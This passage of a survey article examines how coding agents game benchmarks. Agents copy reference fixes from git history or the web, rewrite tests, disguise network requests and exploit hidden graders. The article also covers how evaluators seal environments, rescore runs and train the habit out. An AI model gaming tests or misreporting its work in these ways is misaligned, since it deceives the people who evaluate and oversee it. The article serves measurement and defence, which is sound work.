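Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's rerun of SWE-Bench Pro, but it lost almost seven when Gupta and colleagues ran the same benchmark. They disabled internet access throughout and compared the public containers with copies from which they had removed the later history. They also counted the passing runs in which the agent had used `git show` to open the commit containing the reference fix:

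| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Drop in points | Passed after opening the fix, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 opened the fix was larger than the drop in its score, presumably because it could solve some of those tasks anyway. For Opus 4.6, the drop in score was larger. The count includes only runs in which the agent opened the exact commit, so it misses fixes that the agent read with `git log -p` or found in a nearby commit.

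These were among 13 closed models, ten of which changed by about a point or less. The open model Qwen3-Coder Next fell much further, from 57.8% to 43.4%. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, so Gupta and colleagues had appeared to beat it by more than 13 points, but the advantage disappeared once they removed the later history.

The difference between the two results for Opus 4.6 probably comes from the harness and its instructions. When Gupta and colleagues told the agent to inspect the git history before editing, Qwen3.6 27B's score in the leaky containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. With the later history removed and no such instruction, the model scored 49.7%. Jain also saw more attempts at gaming when Cursor told the model to work without stopping. A drop measured in one harness therefore can't be subtracted from a score obtained in another.

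The two studies also closed different leaks. Gupta and colleagues restricted only the history, so their drops measure that leak alone. Cursor restricted both the history and the network, so its 14.1-point drop can't be divided between them. To separate the two, an evaluator would also have to run the agent with only one leak closed.

### How much history to remove

The simplest approach is to replace the history with a single commit, as Cursor did. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes the same method in its default setup. The new repository contains only the buggy version of the code, so an agent has no forgotten tags or unreachable objects to find.

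The drawback is that the agent also loses the earlier history. When something that used to work breaks, a programmer normally looks through the log for the recent change that broke it. An agent in a single-commit repository can't do this or look up why someone wrote a particular line.

Epoch AI and Gupta et al. keep the repository's earlier history and remove only the later commits. This is closer to real work but takes more care. In *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a code index for agents, a program searches git's storage for later commits once the repository has been pruned, and cancels the run if it finds any. The evaluators also removed links in the task descriptions that could have led the agent to the fix.

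Even so, a later audit found five runs in which the agent opened an older commit that changed one of the files in the reference fix. *Code Isn't Memory* counts these as leaks, although such a commit may contain only background information. Removing these commits would change the task, so the researchers could only detect and exclude the affected runs.

Losing the earlier commit history seems to matter little on these benchmarks. Cursor's single-commit repositories barely affected Opus 4.6's results, even combined with the network restrictions. Losing the history could matter more on tasks that involve tracing when a bug appeared.

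### How much of the web to block

Agents with web access sometimes look up solutions so often that the results are hard to use. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs on SWE-bench Verified because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of them. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-game programming, compared runs with and without network access on tasks taken from repositories. All four configurations in the comparison solved more tasks with access.

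An evaluator can block known sites, allow only approved ones, or block everything except the connection to the model. A list of blocked sites will miss some copies of the fix. Cursor's list of approved package registries is stricter, but a registry may offer a later release of the same project with the bug fixed. Jain describes the approved list as a best-effort control, and the sealed score of 73.0% may still include a few copied fixes.

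Dan and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Liu and Han closed the network completely. Blocking the container's connections is not enough, because some harnesses offer a web search that runs on another company's servers. Dan and colleagues therefore also switched off these search tools in Claude Code and Codex. In one of their runs, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model, but the network controls blocked it.

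Closing the network has several costs:

- **Some tests need the web.** Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason, and it accounts for some of the 16 that Epoch AI leaves out. Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading, after the agent has finished, because 32 of their tasks download software during the tests.
- **Tools may fail to start.** OpenCode, one of the harnesses in Liu and Han's study, downloads its search program the first time an agent uses it. They had to install the program in advance.
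- **Agents lose legitimate information.** *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* notes that some issues contain links or images that an agent can't open offline. Its evaluators accepted this loss because they considered the risk of leaks more serious.

Missing packages can also lead agents to fake dependencies, so a sealed run must be graded in a clean container. These problems are one reason Jain prefers tasks from private repositories. On those tasks, an agent can use the web as it would in ordinary work without finding the answer there.

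### Run-to-run variation

A score can change between two runs even if the evaluator changes nothing. Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 6% to 8% of the results flipped between pass and fail. Most of these flips cancelled out, so the total score moved much less.

For two runs of an unchanged agent, the typical chance difference between the scores (the standard error) is approximately

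√(share of results that flip ÷ number of tasks).

If 7% of results on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks flipped between two runs, the standard deviation of the difference in scores would be about one percentage point, so a difference of up to two points would be unremarkable. Opus 4.8's drop of 14.1 points is far too large to be chance, while Opus 4.6's drop of less than one point in Cursor's harness is indistinguishable from zero.

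The share of flips varies with the model and the tasks. Liu and Han are more cautious, estimating that a comparison of single runs on 445 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about five points. On their set of the 45 hardest tasks, it would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. They also cite a study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points.

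A single run of the benchmark can mislead. The first time they ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on the larger set, the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The second time, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, which would have looked like a real difference if that had been the only run.

Evaluators should therefore repeat both the open and sealed runs with the same model, harness, instructions and effort setting. Gupta and colleagues ran each model five times. Jain gives no margins of error, so the smaller gaps in the Multilingual results, such as 1.1 points for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, are weak evidence of retrieval.

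### SWE-Bench Pro V2

SWE-Bench Pro V2 closes the leaks and also repairs the tasks. Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks:

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
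| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| The grader or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 repaired tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice the roughly 30% that OpenAI estimated were broken. The difference is smaller than it looks, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to the grading files. Some of those changes just stopped the grader from running tests that didn't affect the result.

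The final round of audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them. If the instructions omitted something the tests required, the engineers added it without revealing how the developers had written the fix. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The revised instructions were kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

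The engineers usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault. In one discarded task, an agent could pass with a storage function that did nothing, because the tests checked only error messages. The engineers did not rewrite tests to match the instructions, because that would have changed what the benchmark measured.

Dan and colleagues call their rules for running the benchmark the locked protocol. It closes the network, removes the fixes from the history and gives the agent 50 minutes per task. The grader then uses a clean container to test whatever patch exists. Finally, the researchers checked the tasks by confirming that every reference fix passed and that an empty patch always failed.

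The table gives the results for all 642 tasks and for a "Hard" subset of 51, which Dan and colleagues selected mainly because several families of models had failed them:

| Model | Harness | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
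| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Even with the leaks closed, these scores are much higher than those on the original tasks. The best result on Deng and colleagues' public leaderboard for the original benchmark is 61.5%, from a different set of models. A closer comparison is Gupta and colleagues' score of 79.5% for Opus 5 on the original tasks, with no internet access but the later history in place.

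Much of the 20-point rise to 99.4% probably comes from the repairs. In a sample of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no agent solved when Dan and colleagues ran the original version, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those. To measure gaming, an evaluator therefore has to run the same version of the tasks with the leaks open and closed, because the difference between an original score and a V2 score also includes the effect of the repairs.

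Dan and colleagues also ran Opus 5 on V2 with the network open. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Even if all 25 passed only because of the download, they would have added less than four points to its score. The lookup rate was much lower than the 57% Jain found for Opus 4.8, but the harness and tasks differed as well as the model.

The Hard tasks separate the weaker systems more clearly. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash performed equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard ones and Gemini 30. The top models are too close to rank. Opus 5 solved only four more Hard tasks than Astra, and on a set this small an ordinary rerun could change the order.

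## Why agents take the shortcut, and whether instructions stop it

Closing the leaks stops an agent from copying the fix, but the agent may still look for it. Many researchers suspect that agents learn this habit in training. If so, a one-sentence instruction in the prompt might not be enough to stop it.

### How training rewards the search

GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt with the others in its group:

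advantage = the attempt's reward − the group's average reward.

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task eight times. Six honest attempts fail, and the two that pass both copied the developers' commit. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, so the copied passes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. (Most versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) Training then makes everything the agent did in the two passing runs more likely, including running `git log --all`. If some of the passes had been honest, they would have received the same advantage as the copied ones.

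If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses groups of 16 and discards any with such uniform results. The model therefore learns from tasks it solves only some of the time, and on those tasks a leaked fix can determine whether an attempt passes.

Training environments leak answers in many of the same ways as benchmarks. During the training described in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the agent took reference code from the git history, GitHub and Python packages. The agent in *Maco-RL* copied a working version of the program from `build/lib`, a folder where Python's build tools leave a copy. The MiMo developers found that building a project with the reference fix applied can leave compiled files and logs that reveal the fix, even if the source code is later reset.

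*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that agents learn to retrieve fixes during training. Its developers had removed the later commits and the links to GitHub, but left the network open so that agents could install software. As training improved the model, the agent learned to get the fixes anyway by reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading it again. The developers then blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as `git` or `curl`, and told the agent why. In the trajectories they read from training with this rule, the copying had practically disappeared.

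### A few cheating examples in the training data

A model can also learn to game the tests before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often fine-tune a new model on solutions written by a stronger one, and they usually keep every solution that passes the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when some of those solutions passed by cheating.

Their task is an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and the target 13, for example, the model could answer `2 * 3 + 7`. The model gets the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can change both. It could make the test always return `True`, or change the target to 12 and submit `2 + 3 + 7`. The researchers can detect every such case by checking the answer against the original puzzle, but the training reward doesn't include this check.

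The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on this set and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but with the fine-tuning it ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the few cheating examples and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero, so those examples made the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated even when trained on them.

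The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and measured what share of the solutions that passed them were cheats. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. Models fine-tuned on the cheats mostly rewrote the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code.

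The models had at most eight billion parameters, worked in a single step, and could not look anything up. The experiment shows that a tendency to cheat can spread from a few examples to new tasks, but it does not show that large coding agents learned to search for fixes this way.

### Faulty rewards that taught nothing new

Rewarding bad work doesn't always make it more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python problems. The reward came from the original tests (about three per problem) in one group of runs and from a stricter set (about 105 per problem) in the other.

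In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded solutions passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Zhang checked them all and found that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the stricter tests or other problems the model didn't cause. For two other model families, the share of wrong solutions was 45.4% and 62.8%.

Training had therefore rewarded many wrong programs, but the share of rewarded solutions that failed the stricter tests was about the same at the end of training as at the start. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On new problems, the models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the others. Zhang concludes that the weak tests missed existing errors but didn't teach the models to exploit the tests. The study covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training, so larger models may behave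 differently.

A likely reason for the contrast with retrieval is that each wrong program helps on only one problem. On the problem with the most such errors, all 55 confirmed wrong solutions were different programs. But searching the history for the fix works on every task with the same leak, so training can reinforce the same few commands thousands of times.

Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat on these problems through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another, whereas GPT-OSS models did so much more readily after fine-tuning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained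 Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments that could be gamed. Both models learned to game them reliably and also gamed new environments with a different structure.

### Gui's experiment

If agents have learned to look for the fix, they should look for it even when there is none to find. Gui tested this in November 2026 with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: ten from Linux and five each from FFmpeg and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers). Eight models attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

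The container had no network access, and Gui had removed the later commits and pruned git's storage, so an agent could look for the fix but couldn't find it. Every model used the same harness and instructions in plan mode, in which an agent can read files and propose a patch but can't change anything.

Nearly every model searched at least once. Gui lists the kinds of search seen for each model and task over the three runs, but not how many runs included them. The table below counts how many of nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks had at least one search. It excludes the FFmpeg build failure because searching the installed packages is part of that task.

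| Model | Tasks with a search, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Some of these searches are weak evidence. On one FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3 only listed system folders, which a programmer might do to see what is installed. Others are clear evidence. While working on a Linux networking bug, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that benchmark builders often copy a repository without removing the fix. It checked the remote branch, looked for unreachable commits, tried to contact the Linux project's server and searched the disk for another copy of the source code. It fell back on its own plan only after all of this had failed.

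The models searched more often on harder tasks. None searched on two easy ones, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. Seven of the eight models searched on an LLVM task about debugging information. But Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, so a "hard" task is one that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A task that every model always fails would count as easy. Models trained with GRPO learn most from tasks with mixed results, which fits the idea that training taught the models to search.

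### Whether it is a learned shortcut

Gui argues that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. The experiment shows that agents search even when there is no leak to reward them. But Gui tested only models that were already trained, so the study can't show where the behaviour came from.

Because every model used the same harness, the differences between them probably come from training. The source may be reinforcement learning in leaky environments or ordinary text, which includes git manuals and public discussions of the SWE-bench leak. DeepSeek's comment about how people build benchmarks could have come from either kind of training, or the model could have inferred it during the task.

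Gui also calls the problems unseen, because the tasks came from a private collection rather than a published benchmark. But the projects are public, and their developers fixed these bugs long ago. An agent that recognises FFmpeg can reasonably infer that a fix exists, even if it has never been rewarded for finding one. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled such a fix and tried to download it.

Reports from developers make Gui's explanation more plausible. *MiMo-V2.6*, by the developers of one of the eight models, describes a tendency to game tasks in early experiments. The developers cleaned the training environments, blocked the network and added examples of the model recognising and correcting its error. MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched on three of the nine tasks. The tendency may have survived these measures or had another source.

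A direct test would be to train one copy of a model in a leaky environment and another in a sealed one, then run both on Gui's tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov came close by comparing models before and after training in environments that could be gamed. The Qwen developers compared training with and without their blocking rule, but they looked at what the agent did during training, not at whether it later searched where there was nothing to find.

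### Why Opus 4.8 copied in one study and not in the other

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are the hardest to explain. In Jain's audit at Cursor, it looked up the fix on the web in 57% of runs. In Gui's study, its only recorded searches were package queries about the FFmpeg build failure, and it didn't try to search in any of the 57 runs on the other 19 tasks. If those runs were independent, its true search rate on those tasks would be at most about 5%, and chance couldn't explain the difference between the two studies.

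Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones. Jain's results are for the same model, so that can't be the whole answer. The two studies differed in several other ways:

| | Jain | Gui |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 from SWE-Bench Pro | 20 from a private collection |
| Network | Open | Blocked |
| Later history | Present | Removed |
| Agent can edit files | Yes | No |
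| Effort setting | Maximum | Not stated |
| What counts | Retrieving the fix | Searching for it, even without success |

The definitions can't account for the gap, because Gui's is broader and includes failed searches.

Network access is the most obvious difference, since an agent can't copy a page it can't reach. But it could still have tried, as Gui's other models did. Ludwig and colleagues found that blocking the network hardly changed how often three open models attempted a shortcut. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the rates were 61%, 85% and 90% with network access and 59%, 83% and 91% without it. Opus 4.8 may be different and give up as soon as it sees it is offline. Cursor could check this by counting the attempts in its sealed runs, for which Jain gives only scores.

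Read-only mode is another possible cause. An agent that can't edit files or run tests may treat the job as writing a proposal and be less likely to look for code that passes. The mode didn't stop the other models from searching, but Opus 4.8 may respond to it differently. Neither study compared results with and without read-only mode.

Jain's scores offer some evidence about the effect of the effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the leaks lowered Opus 4.8's score by between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the low, medium and high settings, and by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. If these drops reflect copying, a lower setting in Gui's runs could explain fewer attempts to copy, but probably not a complete absence of them.

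The prompt may matter too. Jain says, without giving figures, that attempts to game the tests increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Gui asked the agents to reason step by step and propose a plan. An agent that is free to stop has less reason to look for another way to pass.

Some combination of plan mode, effort and prompt most likely explains the difference, but nobody has varied these one at a time for Opus 4.8. Results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 also varied greatly with the setting. Its score fell by less than a point when Cursor closed the leaks. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR found the model trying to game the tests in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks. Its methods there included elaborate attempts to steal the grading criteria. A gaming rate therefore describes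 a model in a particular setup, and neither 57% nor zero is the general rate for Opus 4.8.

### What happens when the prompt forbids it

Ludwig and colleagues ran the largest of these prompt experiments. Their harness's standard instructions prohibited editing the tests but didn't mention looking up solutions. For half of the runs, the researchers added a section in which they asked for an original solution and forbade agents to use the project's online repository, later commits, hidden files, installed copies of the code or code remembered from training. They ended the section by warning that they would discard even a correct solution if the agent had sought outside help.

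With the network open, the results before and after this addition were:

| Model | Benchmark | Runs with an attempt | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.7% → 14.2% | 80.6% → 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.7% → 9.8% | 87.7% → 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | SWE-bench Multilingual | 90.1% → 13.8% | 89.6% → 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSWE | 89.1% → 8.0% | 44.5% → 44.5% |
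| GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSWE | 55.5% → 2.9% | 65.5% → 59.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSWE | 74.6% → 4.7% | 62.2% → 59.9% |

Judge models counted the attempts, and they missed many when the prompt forbade outside help. But human reviewers also found a large drop. They checked 100 runs of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in each setting and found attempts in 91 runs without the added instruction and 33 with it.

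The resolved rates support this, and they don't depend on any judge. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where the fixes are online, the three models scored 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9% with the network open and the rule in place. With the network blocked and no rule, they scored 71.2%, 75.1% and 76.9%. The rule lowered the scores about as much as disconnecting the agents did, as we would expect if they had stopped downloading fixes. The judges found attempts to reach the original project in at most 0.2% of the runs with the rule, compared with between 30% and 68% without it.

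The rule's effect on the use of recalled code is less clear. With the network blocked, the share of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs that passed with the help of a shortcut fell from 26.3% to 6.6% once the rule was added. The shortcut was nearly always recalled code, yet the model's score rose by two points. Perhaps it didn't need the recalled code. But an agent can't avoid the influence of code it has seen as easily as it can refrain from running a command, so the model may have kept using the code and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which is where the judges looked.

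Poolside had less success with its one-sentence rule. It added the rule to the prompts for a version of its model that was especially prone to gaming, and in early tests this reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. That version may have had a stronger tendency to game because it came from training in which using the leak was rewarded. The rule was also shorter and included no threat. Poolside reports that the team behind Harbor, the framework for running benchmarks, saw drastic drops on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after adding a similar instruction, but it gives no numbers for either result.

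Instructions can also backfire if developers use them during training. Khalifa and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model fine-tuned on the set with the cheating examples and told it throughout reinforcement learning not to modify the tests. This brought cheating below 20%, but it also lowered the rate of honest success, which settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. Subtracting part of the reward for each cheat worked better, because the model kept improving at the real task.

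### What obedience shows

The simplest explanation for Ludwig and colleagues' results is that the standard prompt didn't forbid the agents to look at newer versions of a project. Programmers routinely do this, so an agent that stops when told to may have been doing what it thought the user wanted.

It's also possible that the agents understood the purpose of the test and ignored it until doing so had negative consequences. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning in Gui's study fits this explanation better, since the agent recognised a benchmark and then looked for the answer. But Gui doesn't mention a rule against this when describing the prompt, so the agent wasn't clearly disobeying an instruction.

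Agents' obedience to an instruction doesn't show whether they had taken the shortcut because they misunderstood the task or because they cared only about passing. The instructions Ludwig and colleagues added told the agents what they wanted, listed what was forbidden and threatened to discard the result. The explanation could have corrected a misunderstanding, or the threat could have deterred agents that cared only about passing. To tell these apart, an evaluator could do one set of runs with only an explanation that the test measures whether the agent can find the fix itself, then add the list of forbidden sources and the threat in separate sets. If the explanation alone were enough to stop the shortcut, misunderstanding would be the better account.

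When a model still tries the shortcut after a clear rule forbids it, the attempt is easier to interpret because, as Poolside argues, it can no longer be blamed on a vague prompt. The three open models almost never broke the rule against going to the original project, but Poolside's model sometimes did. An evaluator who adds such a rule still needs to seal the environment and read the trajectories, because a model that obeys in one harness may not obey in another.

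## Correcting and reporting a score after gaming is found

Once reviewers confirm that an agent gamed some of its runs, the evaluator has to decide how those runs affect the score. In a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the same measure of ability with gamed runs treated in three ways, and the highest result was more than 20 times the lowest.

### Ways to score a gamed run

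The evaluator can count a gamed run as a failure, discard it, repeat the task in a sealed environment, or withdraw the benchmark. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 50 honestly, passes 30 by gaming and fails 20. When the evaluator repeats the 30 gamed tasks in a sealed environment, the agent passes 20.

| Treatment | Score | Assumption about the gamed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score as it is | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | The agent would have passed them all honestly |
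| Count them as failures | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | It would have failed them all |
| Discard them | 50 ÷ 70 = 71% | It would have passed them as often as the other tasks |
| Repeat them sealed | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | It would have done as well as in the sealed runs |
| Withdraw the benchmark | None | None |

Counting gamed runs as failures gives developers a reason to train gaming out of their models, but it can greatly understate what an agent can do. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% at Cursor, compared with 73% in the sealed rerun.

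Discarding the gamed runs is fair only if the gamed tasks are about as hard as the rest. Gui saw agents search for the fix mostly when they were stuck. If that is the pattern, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. The evaluator also has to decide what to do with failed attempts at gaming. If ten of the 20 failures in the example were such attempts and the evaluator discarded those too, the score would be 50 ÷ 60, or 83%, which is higher than before the correction.

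A sealed rerun measures how the agent scores when it can't game the tests, while the other treatments rely on assumptions about this. However, a rerun costs more and may cut the agent off from legitimate documentation. If only the gamed tasks are rerun, an agent that cheated because its honest attempt had failed gets a second chance that it doesn't get on its ordinary failures. Rerunning every task avoids this.

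Withdrawing a benchmark makes sense when its faults are too widespread to correct, as OpenAI decided about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. But withdrawal leaves readers with no estimate for the agent and no way to compare it with earlier agents.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so an 11-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

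GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the prompt and the task's wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
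|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

#### Why the treatment matters so much

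The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve has the form

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*h* ÷ *t*)ᵇ,

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An invented example with only two task lengths shows how sensitive *h* is. Suppose the model games 10% of its runs on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks, and passes every time it does so:

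| Treatment | Pass rate, 8-hour tasks | Pass rate, 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 60% | 40% | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 67% | 53% | about 19 hours |
| Success | 70% | 65% | about 105 hours |

When the gamed runs count as successes, the pass rate drops only five points each time task length doubles, so the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. With equal numbers of tasks at each length, the overall pass rate would rise from 50% to 67.5%, but the time horizon would become nine times as long. Unlike a resolved rate, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no upper limit.

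METR's longest tasks take about a day, so its estimates of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations too. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks. That is why the confidence interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

#### Choosing between the figures

The standard rule, which counts a cheating run as a failure, gives the most cautious figure for someone deciding whether to rely on the model. But it could hide a dangerous ability from a safety assessor, because a model that cheated on a long task might have been able to complete it honestly. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, though, because any cheating METR didn't detect still counts as success.

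METR therefore drew instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. From this, METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions because of their review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The published report still includes the awkward results and the treatment that produced each one.

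### IQuest-Coder-V1's correction

IQuestLab corrected its IQuest-Coder-V1 model's SWE-bench Verified score from 81.4% to 76.2% by rerunning the benchmark. It had published the model's trajectories, and users who examined them noticed that the agent had read later commits. The technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1* gives the original score and describes the rerun.

The developers confirm the corrected score in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model's download page, IQuestLab's *IQuest Coder V1 40B Instruct*, links to a statement titled "Clarification: Regarding the Performance of IQuest-Coder-V1".

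In the technical report's comparison, the original score of 81.4% would have put the model first, just above Claude Opus 4.5. At the corrected score of 76.2%, it ties with Gemini 3 Pro and falls behind four other closed models, though it still leads the open ones.

The comparison table lists the same SWE-bench score, 76.2%, for two versions of the model, Loop-Instruct and Loop-Thinking. Their scores on two other benchmarks are also identical, which looks like a copying error. A chart elsewhere in the report labels the SWE-bench result as Loop-Instruct's.

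Other ways of handling the copied runs would have given different scores. If all of the roughly 122 runs in which RDI found copying passed, counting them as failures would have reduced the score to 57.0%, and discarding them would have given 75.4%. The rerun is the best guide to what the model can do without the leak, but the 57.0% is closer to what it earned in the original run.

### Artificial Analysis changes its benchmarks

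After finding copied fixes in SWE-Bench Pro, Artificial Analysis replaced its version of the benchmark with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. The index combines several benchmarks into one score. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis made the same replacement in its Intelligence Index.

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the change but doesn't give rankings from before and after it. DeepSWE's own ranking put GPT-5.5 first, according to VentureBeat. Mentat lists scores of 70% for GPT-5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.7. The current index is a plain average of three benchmarks. If the June version was calculated the same way, a 16-point gap on one benchmark would make a difference of about five points in the index.

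A change in rank after such a swap wouldn't show how much gaming had inflated the old scores, because the swap changes the tasks as well as removing the leak. DeepSWE's reference fixes average 668 changed lines, according to Mentat, about six times the average for SWE-Bench Pro. An agent could drop in the ranking because it had copied fixes on the old benchmark or because it struggles with large changes.

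DeepSWE stayed in the index only until October, when Artificial Analysis replaced it with FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's work.

By then, Artificial Analysis had also begun to correct individual runs. Since August it has given a score of zero to any pass that its checks identify as gaming. It publishes a reward hacking rate for each benchmark, which is the share of all attempts that passed and then lost their score for gaming. It publishes the rate only after reviewing every passing attempt.

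On Terminal-Bench, where an attempt either passes or fails, readers can use this rate to recover the original score:

raw score = corrected score + reward hacking rate.

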